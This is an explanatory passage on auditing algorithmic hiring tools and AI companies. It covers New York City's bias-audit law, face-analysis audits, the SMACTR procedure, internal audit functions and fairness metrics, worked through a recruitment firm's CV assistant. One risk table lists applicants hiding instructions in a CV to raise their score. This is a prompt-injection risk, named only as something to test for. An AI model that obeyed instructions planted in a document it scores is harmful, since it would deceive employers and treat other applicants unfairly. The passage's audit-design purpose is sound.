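Most of these laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effects, but New York City's Local Law 144 is the exception. The city passed it in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. An employer may not use an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

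The auditor's main task is to calculate selection-rate ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. Each ratio divides the rate at which the tool selects people from one group by the rate for the group with the highest rate. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool strongly favours men can comply by publishing that result, though it may then face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

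*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined how employers responded. The researchers had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. Some may not use such tools. Others may use a tool outside the city's definition, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets this definition, and does not have to tell anyone what it decided.

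A New York employer that buys the recruitment firm's assistant can conclude that it needs no audit if it decides that the assistant's score counts for no more than a recruiter's own reading of the CV. An applicant who found no audit on its website could not tell whether the employer had made this decision or ignored the law.

The researchers call this situation "null compliance", meaning that a missing audit doesn't show whether an employer complied with the law. The compliance rate is therefore very uncertain. The 18 published audits would mean about 90% compliance if 5% of the 391 employers (about 20) used a tool covered by the law, but only 9% if half of them (about 196) did.

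Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. This is weak evidence that hiring tools in general are fair, because an employer that receives a bad result can stop using the tool or decide that the law never applied to it. In either case, applicants never see the audit. *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024), which drew on interviews with 16 people working with the law, found that most companies considered their tools exempt. The interviewees also described great difficulty getting data from employers and the companies that sold the tools.

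Audits that did take place could vary widely. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules let the auditor decide how to examine the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers may leave out some historical data as long as they disclose this. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also report problems with data reliability and with which groups the tests include. They run a company that sells auditing software, so they have an interest in more thorough audits but also see the data that employers supply.

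### How the city enforced it

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and received two in the law's first two years. Applicants rarely know that software has scored them, let alone whether anyone audited it, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of how many employers complied. Some people who wanted to complain may also have failed to get through, since operators at the city's helpline misdirected 75% of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made about hiring tools.

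The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. Some of these may not be violations, because the auditors faced the same uncertainty about which tools the law covers, but the difference still suggests that the department's checks missed a lot.

Poor compliance probably had less to do with small fines than with the low risk of getting caught. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could in theory owe about $546,000, far more than a simple audit would cost. A city that wanted better results from the same law could start by requiring every employer that uses hiring software to disclose it, and those that consider themselves exempt to explain why. This would give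 inspectors a list of employers to check.

### Named and unnamed face-analysis companies

Outsiders can also put pressure on companies without any law, by testing their products and publishing the results. The best-known example is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that classified people in photographs as men or women. The software came from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and found that the products were least accurate for women with darker skin. They named the companies, and newspapers covered the story widely.

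Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested or named.

| Company | Named in the first study | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2018 | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
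| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | – | 31.4% | – | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | – | 22.5% | – | 6.6% |

All three named companies had released new versions, and each company's software improved most for the group on which it had done worst. Errors for the other groups fell or stayed very low, so the companies did not make the software fairer by making it worse for everyone else. The speed of the change suggests that the problem had been fairly easy to fix and that nobody had made it a priority.

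Nobody tested the unnamed companies in 2017, which weakens the comparison with them. Amazon's error rate might have been 31% all along, or it might have fallen from, say, 50% as the whole industry improved. The researchers also did not choose at random which companies to name, and five companies is a very small sample. IBM's 2018 result was closer to Kairos's than to Microsoft's.

The improvement may also have been narrow. The named companies knew which kind of photograph had embarrassed them and could have concentrated on portraits of that kind. A low error rate on official portraits is weak evidence of accuracy on blurred images from a security camera. The numbers also do not show whether the companies began to test their other products for fairness, which would matter more in the long run.

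Together, the results are good evidence that public exposure prompted the named companies to repair this fault, but much weaker evidence that exposure changes how companies work. Some practitioners in the older studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed had instructions to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" rather than to look for harmful biases. A company that works this way will fix the faults that newspapers report and leave others in place. Exposure also depends on outsiders being able to test the product, which is easy with software that anyone can send photographs to and very hard with a hiring tool that only employers can use.

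### Does the law mostly produce paperwork?

Critics of legal duties argue that companies respond by producing documents without changing their products. Local Law 144 and practitioners' own fears of box-ticking support this argument. The law required one narrow calculation, let employers decide whether the requirement applied to them, and attached no consequence to a bad result beyond publication.

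But the review by Deng and colleagues has better examples. Practitioners in Germany described formal requirements for explaining their models' outputs, which they attributed partly to regulation, and other studies in the review link new laws to more internal audits of transparency. These accounts come from interviews, and customers were asking for the same things, so it is hard to say how much the law contributed. Deng and colleagues also point out that companies start to build up staff and procedures when they expect a law, so part of its effect may come before it applies. The EU's postponement could weaken this early effect, because companies that hired testers in time for August 2026 would have spent less by waiting.

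Paperwork also has some value. An auditor can do very little at a company that keeps no records, and a false record at least gives a regulator something to disprove. The objection to paperwork is strongest against laws that require a document but let the company decide what goes in it, which is partly the case with the state frameworks. Illinois's audits should make empty frameworks easier to spot, but the Attorney General will have to read the reports and act on them. New York City's experience suggests this may not happen unless staff are assigned to it.

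### When a test result becomes evidence

Legal pressure can also discourage testing, because a company that never runs a test has no results that could be used against it. In an American discrimination case, the applicant's lawyers can ask the court to make a company hand over relevant documents, including its own test results. If the recruitment firm found in week 13 that its assistant recommends women 70% as often as men, and launched without fixing the problem, the test report would show both the disparity and that managers knew about it.

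A cautious lawyer may therefore advise against testing, or have it done under legal privilege, which keeps communications between lawyers and clients out of court. Privilege works only if few people see the results, so the engineers who could fix the fault may not see them. It is hard to know how common this is, because there is no record of the tests that companies decided not to run on a lawyer's advice.

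The argument is weaker than it sounds as a reason not to test at all. American employment law can hold an employer liable for a selection method that disadvantages a group without good reason, even if the disadvantage is unintended. A rejected applicant's experts can often work out the disparity from the employer's hiring records, whether or not anyone tested the tool. Software companies may face such claims too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a rejected applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against the company that supplied the screening software. A company that doesn't test learns about the problem from the other side's expert, after several years of unfair rejections.

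Legislators can reduce the legal risk of testing. In Europe, companies that wanted to test for racial bias had to worry about whether they could lawfully hold data on race. The EU's 2026 amendment allows many more of them to use such data to detect and correct bias, though only where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. Red teams may also have to try to make a system produce child sexual abuse material to find out whether it can. The amendment bans such systems, but explains that the new ban should not prevent this testing where national law permits it.

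The Illinois law excuses a developer's incorrect statements about risk if they were reasonable and made in good faith. It also exempts auditors' working papers in the state's files from public-records requests. But it leaves people's rights under other laws intact, and this exemption does not by itself stop a court from ordering a developer to produce a document. So a developer that expects lawsuits may still prefer its auditors to write as little as possible.

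The recruitment firm should settle this with its lawyer before the fairness test begins in week 12. They need to agree on who will receive the results, and the list must include the engineers who would make the repairs. They should also agree that every serious finding will lead to either a repair and a retest or a written decision by a named executive. If the assistant recommends women 70% as often as men in week 13 and 95% as often in week 22, the file will contain both the embarrassing first result and proof that the firm acted on it.

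## Running an internal audit

The recruitment firm's internal auditor will keep both test results in one file. The best-known procedure for building such a file is SMACTR, which Raji and colleagues published in 2020, when most of them worked at Google. It is named after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Raji and colleagues call auditing "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical" and see the slowness as an advantage when a system could do serious harm.

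The paper explains the stages of an audit with two invented projects: a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles, and a tool that screens families for possible child abuse. Because both are invented, the paper offers a detailed proposal but no evidence from a real audit that the procedure prevents harm.

### What the procedure takes from other industries

Raji and colleagues borrowed three practices from aerospace, where engineers who build critical aircraft systems work to a maximum of one failure per billion hours of use. The first is the design checklist, which they warn should avoid yes-or-no questions because people can tick them without thinking. The second is traceability, which means linking each requirement to its source and to the part of the design that meets it. This is hard in AI because nobody can point to the numbers inside a model that make it treat applicants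 fairly. The third is failure modes and effects analysis, a systematic search for the ways a product could fail.

US law requires makers of medical devices to keep a design history file, which records how they designed, reviewed and tested each product. They must also declare each product's intended use, which determines how strict the controls are. The same image-recognition algorithm needs far more checking if doctors use it to find tumours than if people use it to find pictures of cats.

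The principle of free access to people and records comes from financial auditors. Internal auditors outside the heavily regulated industries contributed the habit of asking product teams "what could go wrong" at each step and listing the answers in a risk register. Raji and colleagues also cite surveys of tax compliance, which suggest that companies respect an audit more when the auditors follow a fixed and tested method.

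Engineers in these industries usually write down the requirements before they build, while AI teams often change the product every week. Aviation owes its safety record to regulators, airlines and manufacturers together, so a company that copies only its internal audits should not expect the same results.

### The five stages and what follows

| Stage | Who does the work | Main documents | Decision it feeds |
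|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Auditors, using the product team's requirements and the company's principles | Ethical review of the intended use; social impact assessment | What to examine, and whether the project fits the principles at all |
| Mapping | Auditors, who interview engineers and managers | Map of the people involved; interview notes; first failure analysis | Which risks to test first |
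| Artifact collection | Engineers and the product team supply records; auditors check them | Checklist; datasheets; model cards | Whether testing can begin |
| Testing | Auditors | Test results; risk chart | How serious each risk is |
| Reflection | Auditors and engineers together | Repair plan; design history file; summary report | What to repair, and what to tell senior managers |
| After the audit | Senior managers and engineers | Agreed repair plan | Whether to launch, change or abandon the product |

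In the scoping stage, the auditors study what the system is for, who it could harm and what happened when others built something similar, but they hardly touch the system itself. Raji and colleagues want a review board with varied backgrounds to discuss the project, because developers rarely notice their own assumptions. The recruitment firm's auditor would do this in weeks 1 and 2. She should write down the intended use, which is to advise a recruiter who makes the final choice, and also an easily foreseen one, in which a busy recruiter rejects everyone with a low score without opening the CV.

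Mapping, in week 3, consists mostly of interviews. Decisions that make sense separately can do harm together, and nobody sees this until someone talks to everyone who made them. Suppose an engineer set the score needed for an "interview" recommendation at 70 because it looked right in a demonstration. The product manager assumed that customers would adjust it, and the designer left the setting out of the recruiter's screen. Each of them could give the auditor a sensible reason, but together they have fixed a cut-off without considering applicants.

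In weeks 4–11, the auditors collect artifacts, the documents that the project should have produced. The two most important are the datasheet, which records where a dataset came from and what it suits, and the model card, which gives a model's intended use and its performance for different groups. In the photo booth example, the datasheet shows that about 78% of the people in the training pictures were 45 or younger, so the auditors know to test the booth on older customers. If a document is missing, the auditors can write it themselves or make the team write it.

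In weeks 12–21, the fairness test and the red team supply most of the evidence for the testing stage. The auditor checks that they cover the risks from the mapping stage and adds her own tests where they don't. She then rates each risk as high, medium or low on a chart, based on its likelihood and severity.

Auditors can test only for failures they think of. In *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2023) worked with 12 practitioners at nine technology companies who had brought users into their testing, partly to cover their own teams' blind spots. The practitioners struggled to recruit people with the relevant experience. They also found that majority voting can hide the bias the audit is meant to uncover. If one tester in ten notices that the assistant marks applicants down for a career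 break to raise children, the other nine's failure to report it does not show that she is wrong.

During reflection, in weeks 22 and 23, the auditor compares the results with the firm's principles and agrees a repair plan with the engineers. The photo booth company might retrain its model on more varied faces and turn the smile trigger off by default. Work on the child abuse screening tool might have to stop. The auditor then gathers everything into a design history file and writes a summary for the executives, who decide in week 24.

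Raji and colleagues leave open how close to equal a system's performance for different groups must be before auditors can accept it. They hope the field will develop thresholds like those in safety engineering. Until it does, each company has to choose its own, and it should do so before it sees the results. The procedure also does not require managers to accept the repair plan.

### Scoring three failures of the CV assistant

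The auditors start the failure analysis during mapping, use it to choose tests, and revise it when the results come in. In the traditional engineering version, a team gives each possible failure three scores from 1 to 10, for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. A 10 for detection means the company would almost certainly not notice the failure before it hurt someone. The team multiplies the scores and deals with the highest-scoring failures first.

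In week 3, the recruitment firm's auditor and engineers might produce this list:

| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates its language model and applicants' scores shift | 7 | 4 | 8 | 224 |
| An applicant hides instructions in a CV and gets a high score | 5 | 7 | 6 | 210 |
| The assistant recommends women less often than equally qualified men | 8 | 5 | 4 | 160 |

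The likelihood score of 5 for bias against women is a guess, because nobody has tested the assistant yet. If the true figure is 8, the product becomes 8 × 8 × 4 = 256 and the failure moves from last place to first. If it is 2, the product is only 64. When an uncertain score could change a failure's rank this much, there is good reason to test that failure early, whatever its current rank.

The choice of which scores to multiply matters as much as their values. Raji and colleagues' risk chart combines only likelihood and severity, leaving out detection. Multiplying those two gives 40 for bias against women, 35 for hidden instructions and 28 for the supplier's update, the reverse of the order in the table. Neither order is wrong, because likelihood times severity shows where the most harm is likely, and including detection gives extra weight to harm that could continue unnoticed for months.

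The firm can also use the list to estimate how much a precaution would help. If it has the assistant score the same 200 test CVs every week and compares the results, it should notice a change in the supplier's model within days. That might reduce the difficulty of detection from 8 to 2, and the product from 224 to 56, even though the supplier would update its model just as often.

A severity of 8 is not twice as bad as a 4 in any measurable sense, so the product of the scores is less exact than it looks. Multiplication can also give a rare disaster a low product. A leak of every applicant's CV might score 10 for severity, 1 for likelihood and 3 for detection, giving a product of only 30. The auditor should therefore investigate anything with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its product. She should also write a sentence explaining each score, because the engineers can dispute a reason more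 usefully than a number.

### AstraZeneca's audit without model tests

The pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca published ethical principles for data and AI in November 2020. In the last quarter of 2021, it had a professional services firm audit how well its staff had adopted them. For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) followed the company for 12 months, sat in on meetings and interviewed 18 people. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, which is a reason for caution, though the paper includes several unflattering details about the company.

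AstraZeneca's internal audit department coordinated the work and the contractors carried it out. They reviewed the company's overall arrangements for governing AI, then looked more closely at selected projects that built or used it. In both parts they interviewed decision-makers and read samples of documents, but did not examine any source code, datasets or model outputs. One employee was surprised that the questions were all about assumptions and paperwork, and said they didn't see what this had to do with AI.

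Even this fairly light audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of people's time, roughly a year's work for one person. AstraZeneca also had about four full-time staff introducing its AI governance during 2020 and 2021. A company with 76,000 employees can easily spare that much time. At the recruitment firm, 2,000 hours would be 38% of its five engineers' time before the launch, so its auditor needs a much narrower scope.

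Much of the difficulty came before the audit, when AstraZeneca had to decide what counted as AI. One manager insisted, "We are not doing any AI projects", and described the work as large-scale analysis with standard statistics. Internal auditors worried that a narrow definition would miss risks, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would add bureaucracy to methods they had used safely for years. The company settled the question by giving examples. Its rules excluded a routine statistical test in a data analysis but covered an automated test that assigned patients to groups in a clinical trial.

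Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2022), a team that included AstraZeneca employees, recommend this approach in *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* after "countless meetings" on the subject. However, examples do not produce a complete list of a company's AI systems. AstraZeneca had no such list, so the contractors relied on the business units to suggest projects for closer review. Managers who can choose which projects the auditors see will probably not suggest the ones with the most problems.

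The audit also showed how slowly principles spread. AstraZeneca took over six months to write them and another year to introduce them, and when the contractors arrived, some parts of the company still didn't know about the document that explained them. Research staff, who often worked with patients' data, thought of risk as harm to patients, while commercial staff thought of money and contracts. Mökander and Floridi conclude that auditors should check legal compliance the same way everywhere but let each unit describe its own risks.

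Because an audit was coming, managers began to discuss the principles with their teams, and business units set up procedures to show that they followed them. Some interviewees thought the preparations took up too much attention. AstraZeneca spent 2,000 hours on the audit and learned a good deal about gaps in its management, but nothing directly about whether its models were fair. Mökander and Floridi did not measure whether any AI system improved, and they accept that an audit of this kind cannot establish how a system affects people.

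### Whom the auditor answers to

The department that coordinated the work at AstraZeneca is an internal audit function, a narrower term than "internal audit". *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) distinguishes the loose sense of internal audit, which covers any audit by a company's own employees, including one that follows SMACTR, from an internal audit function, which is a permanent team that checks how well the company manages its risks. This team reports to the board of directors, which can replace the senior managers.

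Many large companies divide the work according to the Three Lines Model. The first line is the people who make the product and are responsible for its risks. Specialists in the second line help them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors, the third line, check the other two without taking part in the work. At the recruitment firm, the three lines are the product team, the responsible AI specialist and the internal auditor.

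Having internal audit report to the board matters because most directors work part-time and know mainly what the executives tell them. A chief risk officer might report that a new model is safe to release. The head of internal audit would tell the directors how far they can trust that report, pointing out, for example, that the team that built the model also designed and ran the tests.

Schuett thinks internal audits would be especially useful for checking the safety frameworks of the largest AI developers. When he wrote, several of these frameworks committed the company to pause if a model became too capable for its safeguards. A pause would be expensive, so everyone involved has a reason to decide the safeguards are good enough. Internal auditors could attend the meetings, read the documents and find out whether staff had seriously considered if the safeguards were adequate. They could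 also receive reports from employees who are afraid to go to their managers.

He acknowledges that auditors slow down releases, that few people know both auditing and AI, and that senior managers often find informal ways to influence a formally independent team. The evidence in favour of internal audits comes from other industries, where studies have linked internal audit functions to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. These studies don't prove that the auditors caused the difference, because well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors.

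In the 2024 revision of his paper, Schuett wrote that, based only on public information, no leading developer seemed to have an internal audit function. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) gave the most detailed response in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They accept his argument and work out the practical choices he left open. They also found that developers still mostly paid outsiders to test particular models or certify their security, and saw little sign that anyone checked whether the company as a whole followed its safety framework.

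Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give someone responsibility for assessing how well they manage the most serious risks, and the results must go to the board or an equivalent body. The code does not require this to be an internal audit function. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's public summary under the code and its framework under Californian law, so an internal auditor there could check much of the company's conduct against a single document.

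Progress looks uneven. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine AI companies with the help of seven outside experts. It recommended that Google DeepMind establish an independent audit and clarify who can halt a deployment, and that Meta set up a way to audit its safety framework. The institute campaigns on extreme risks from AI, and the companies could meet its audit recommendations with either internal or outside auditors. Even so, the recommendations suggest that the need Schuett described remained in July 2026.

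The word "independent" can be misleading in company documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that companies sometimes use it for an internal audit team that is only partly independent of product teams. Such a team may be very useful to the board, but the company still pays its members' salaries.

### Choosing what to audit

Few companies can afford to put every system through all five stages, and Raji and colleagues deliberately leave it to others to choose which systems to audit. AstraZeneca classed its systems as low, medium or high risk, based on the harm each could do to people or the company and how far it made decisions without human judgement. Higher-risk systems received closer oversight.

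Gomez and colleagues plan audits around risks instead of products. The auditors list the most serious risks, score them for likelihood and impact, and trace the steps by which each could lead to harm. They then look for the controls meant to interrupt those steps. For a cyberattack carried out with a developer's model, these include pre-release tests for hacking ability, filters that block dangerous answers, and staff who respond when someone gets past the filters. Each control is a candidate for an audit, and the board approves the final plan.

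The second method suits a developer with one model behind many products, while the first is simpler for a company with many separate tools. Suppose the recruitment firm also sells a program that schedules interviews and another that drafts job advertisements. The CV assistant is high risk because it affects who gets a job and recruiters may follow its advice without thinking. The advertisement writer might be medium risk, since its wording could discourage some applicants, and the scheduler might be low risk. Product managers have a reason to prefer low ratings, so each year the auditor should choose one product rated low risk at random and check its rating.

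The company must also decide what kind of evidence it needs. Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model itself, of the technical systems around it, and of the company's governance. Auditing a model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it requires scarce specialists, and the results go out of date quickly as people find new ways to misuse the model. Governance audits are cheaper, and their results stay current for longer because a company changes its committees less often than its models.

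An audit that covers only governance can miss technical faults. In 2017, attackers stole data from the credit-reporting company Equifax. The company had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents, but its staff had failed to repair a known fault in its software. An auditor who read only the policies could have given the company a good report. The recruitment firm's auditor should therefore spend most of her time on the assistant itself, then check a few points of governance that could undo the technical work, such as who can cancel a test.

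### Own staff, contractors and timing

Employees know how the company works and can see confidential material without it leaving the company. Outsiders often have skills employees lack, and their conclusions carry more weight with customers and regulators. Gomez and colleagues prefer to combine the two, with a permanent head of audit who decides what to examine and hires specialists for particular tasks. The arrangement can change as a company grows. The British bank Monzo outsourced its whole internal audit in 2018, later shared the work with contractors, and by 2024 did most of it with its own staff.

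Contractors are not automatically more independent. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. A contractor that also sells the company advice or software has another reason to avoid upsetting it. The person who signs the contract should therefore be outside the product team, and the contractor should not have helped build anything it will examine.

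The usual professional practice is to audit high-risk areas every year and low-risk ones every two or three years. That is slow for AI. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a developer could release three between yearly audits. They suggest keeping the yearly cycle for governance and adding short reviews of six to eight weeks after an incident or an unexpected jump in a model's abilities.

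Continuous auditing uses software to check records and controls all the time. It finds problems sooner and takes less of engineers' time, but somebody has to build the software and check that it works. For the recruitment firm, a sensible compromise is a full audit before launch, the weekly run of 200 test CVs afterwards, and another full audit if the firm changes supplier or sells the assistant for a new purpose.

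### How audits fail, and the signs

Vague standards are probably the most common weakness, because companies write principles to inspire agreement. AstraZeneca promised to treat people "fairly and equitably", and an auditor can't fail a product against that promise without first deciding what it means. Standards may be too vague if a report finds that every product meets every principle, or if two auditors reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Executives can prevent this by agreeing measurable criteria before testing starts, as the recruitment firm's executives do in weeks 1–3.

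Audit criteria that are too precise encourage box-ticking. AstraZeneca's contractors avoided yes-or-no checklists and asked open questions about how and why teams had built their systems. One of them told Mökander and Floridi that the best information came from follow-up questions. A good audit needs fixed criteria for the decision and open questions to find what the criteria miss.

An auditor can easily spot missing records by checking when documents were created. If a team created all its design documents in the week before her visit, it was probably reconstructing the reasons for its decisions from memory. These documents can still help the next team, but she should mark them as written afterwards and compare them with interviews with engineers and the system's logs.

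When a company buys a model, an auditor can test what it does but cannot check how the supplier built it, even if the company keeps good records. When AstraZeneca's auditors asked about the data behind one supplier's system, an employee replied that he had tried to get it "but without success". The auditor's report should state this limit plainly, because if it doesn't mention the supplier, readers may assume that someone checked. Professional standards let auditors offer "limited assurance", a weaker conclusion, when they lack the evidence for a stronger one.

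The best time to ask a supplier for information is before signing the contract, when the supplier still wants the sale. Mökander and colleagues advise companies to add ethical criteria to their existing purchasing process and to apply the same rules to systems they buy and systems they build. Otherwise, a manager whose project would fail an audit could pay another company to build it.

Even an honest auditor is in a weak position if she reports to the product's owner. Warning signs include an owner who edits her drafts, has a say in her bonus or decides which documents she may see. Another is that faults drop from "high" to "medium" between the draft and the final report without new evidence. The recruitment firm has partly avoided this problem because its auditor reports to an executive outside the product team. That executive still wants the firm to make its sales, so the auditor should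 also have the right to take serious findings straight to the board. She should not audit controls that she recently helped to design.

Even a well-run audit achieves little if nobody has to respond to its findings. Most algorithm auditors say organisations have ignored some of their recommendations, and the clearest sign of this is the same fault appearing in two successive reports. The sample report by Gomez and colleagues addresses this by giving each finding a risk rating, a recommendation, a response from management, a deadline and an owner.

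Suppose the recruitment firm's auditor discovers in week 10 that the assistant does not record which version of the supplier's model produced each score. She would rate the fault high, because the firm could not otherwise explain a sudden change in its recommendations. She might recommend that the engineers add the version number to every score by week 14, and name the lead engineer as the owner of the fix. In week 15 she would check 20 scores herself for the version number. If the product manager thinks the work can wait until after the launch, the executive in charge of the product has to agree in writing and give a reason, which goes into the file with the finding.

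## Testing for unfair treatment of groups

A ten-step procedure produces the test result that the recruitment firm's auditor files in week 13. Calculation is only one of the steps, and the firm has to start five of them before it has an assistant to test.

| Step | At the recruitment firm | Weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Name the harm | Qualified applicants lose interviews because of the group they belong to | 1 |
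| Choose the groups | Sex, age, ethnicity and a few combinations | 1–2 |
| Obtain group data lawfully | Past applicants state their groups voluntarily | 2–8 |
| Choose a measure | Selection-rate ratio, backed by the difference in true-positive rates | 3 |
| Set a threshold | Repair below 0.8, investigate below 0.9 | 3 |
| Collect enough cases | 800 CVs from past applicants | 4–11 |
| Compute | Rates, ratio and interval for each group | 12–13 |
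| Investigate | Find which CVs account for the gap | 13–14 |
| Fix | Change the assistant's instructions | 14–15 |
| Retest | The same CVs, then new ones | 15 and 22 |

### The harm and the groups

A test for one kind of unfairness can easily miss another. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several kinds of harm. Allocative harm occurs when a group loses opportunities or money. Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works less well for some people, and representational harm occurs when it stereotypes, demeans or ignores them. The CV assistant could cause all three. It might recommend too few qualified women, misread CVs that list foreign universities, or describe men as "ambitious" and women with the same record as "helpful". A test that only counted recommendations would not detect that difference in wording.

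Naming the harm also keeps people from misunderstanding each other. For the doctoral dissertation *Measuring the Immeasurable*, Jessie Smith (2025) interviewed 21 experts on fairness in machine learning. One had seen teams use "fairness" for almost any need other than profit. Teams that said exactly what they meant were much better at working on the problem.

Teams are poor at anticipating which harms to test for, so some companies have asked the public for help. In 2021 Twitter ran a "bias bounty", a contest for users to find harmful biases in its image-cropping software. In Deng and colleagues' study of user-engaged auditing, practitioners found it hard to instruct such testers. People may not know where to start without guidance, but detailed guidance can lead them to overlook the same harms the company did.

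Groups need to be chosen with the same care because an average can hide the people who fare worst. *Actionable Auditing* found the highest error rates for darker-skinned women, and a test of women as a whole would have understated them. But the combinations multiply quickly. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and two age bands make 20 combinations, so 800 CVs would leave an average of 40 in each. A selection rate of 30% measured on 40 CVs has a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 percentage points. And if the firm ran 20 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, it should expect about one false alarm even if the assistant were perfectly fair. It makes more sense to pick two or three combinations in advance, each for a stated reason, and to check any surprises in the others with new data.

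### Getting the group data

CVs rarely state the applicant's ethnicity, and many don't state sex or age. The best source for these details is the applicants themselves. A customer can ask past applicants to fill in a voluntary form that recruiters never see. The customer then passes the answers to the firm with a code number in place of each name. The firm needs its lawyer's approval first, since the rules differ between countries and some groups have stronger legal protection than others. The firm should also record how many people declined, because those who answer may not be typical.

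The cheap alternative is to guess each person's group from their name. Suppose the assistant recommends 30% of 600 men and 22% of 200 women, a ratio of 0.73, and that software guesses sex correctly for 90% of each. The group labelled "women" then contains 180 women and 60 men, and the assistant recommends 24% of them. The rate for the group labelled "men" is 29.7%. The ratio between these groups is 0.81, so a 10% error rate, which many people would accept, has hidden more than a quarter of the gap. Random mistakes in group labels nearly always shrink a gap.

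Missing demographic data is a common obstacle. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, financial companies faced restrictions on collecting and using this data, and the same restrictions made it hard for companies in other fields to recruit testers from marginalised communities. A firm that screens CVs but cannot get real group data can still test its system with CVs that differ only in the name, though this shows only whether the name affects the result.

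### Three measures that disagree

Suppose the 800 CVs come from past applicants for engineering jobs. Experienced recruiters have read each one without seeing the name or the assistant's score, and marked the applicant as qualified or not. The results look like this:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 200 |
| Qualified, according to the recruiters | 300 (50%) | 60 (30%) |
| Recommended for interview | 180 (30%) | 44 (22%) |
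| Qualified and recommended | 150 | 30 |
| Not qualified but recommended | 30 | 14 |

The selection-rate ratio compares how often the assistant recommends people from each group, whether or not they are qualified:

Selection-rate ratio = (recommended women ÷ all women) ÷ (recommended men ÷ all men) = 0.22 ÷ 0.30 = 0.73

By this measure women do considerably worse. The true-positive rate looks only at qualified applicants and asks what share of them the assistant recommends:

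Difference in true-positive rates = (30 ÷ 60) − (150 ÷ 300) = 50% − 50% = 0

Now there is no gap, because a qualified woman has the same chance of being recommended as a qualified man. The false-positive rate, the share of unqualified applicants whom the assistant wrongly recommends, is also the same for women and men, at 10%.

Calibration is about what a score means to the person reading it. A score is equally well calibrated for both groups if applicants with the same score are equally likely to be qualified:

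P(qualified | score *s*, woman) = P(qualified | score *s*, man), for every score *s*

When the assistant answers only yes or no, the firm can compare what share of the men and women who got the same answer were qualified. Of the men the assistant recommended, 83% (150 of 180) were qualified, compared with 68% (30 of 44) of the women. A recruiter who noticed this might start to trust recommendations of women less.

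The three results conflict because the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of qualified applicants. If *b* is the base rate, *T* the true-positive rate and *F* the false-positive rate, then:

Share of recommended applicants who are qualified = *Tb* ÷ (*Tb* + *F*(1 − *b*))

With *T* at 50% and *F* at 10%, a base rate of 50% gives 83% and a base rate of 30% gives 68%. The firm could raise the women's figure to 83% by recommending only 6 unqualified women instead of 14, but that would cut the women's selection rate to 18% and the ratio to 0.60. If it instead recommended 60 women to equalise the selection rates, and half of the 16 additional women were qualified, the true-positive rate would rise to 63% for women and stay at 50% for men.

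Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* that many measures of group fairness are impossible to satisfy at the same time. The exceptions are when the groups have equal base rates or the system makes no mistakes. The conflict is much milder when base rates are close. For example, with base rates of 50% and 45% and the same error rates, the selection-rate ratio would be 0.93, and the shares of recommended applicants who are qualified would be 83% and 80%. A team should work out how large its conflict is before deciding that fairness is mathematically impossible.

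It should also question the base rates. Suppose the recruiters undervalued some women's experience, and 20 of the 140 women they marked as unqualified could have done the job. If the assistant recommended 2 of those 20, the true-positive rate for women would be 32 out of 80, or 40%. The measured gap of zero would then hide a true gap of ten points, because the assistant and the recruiters made the same mistake.

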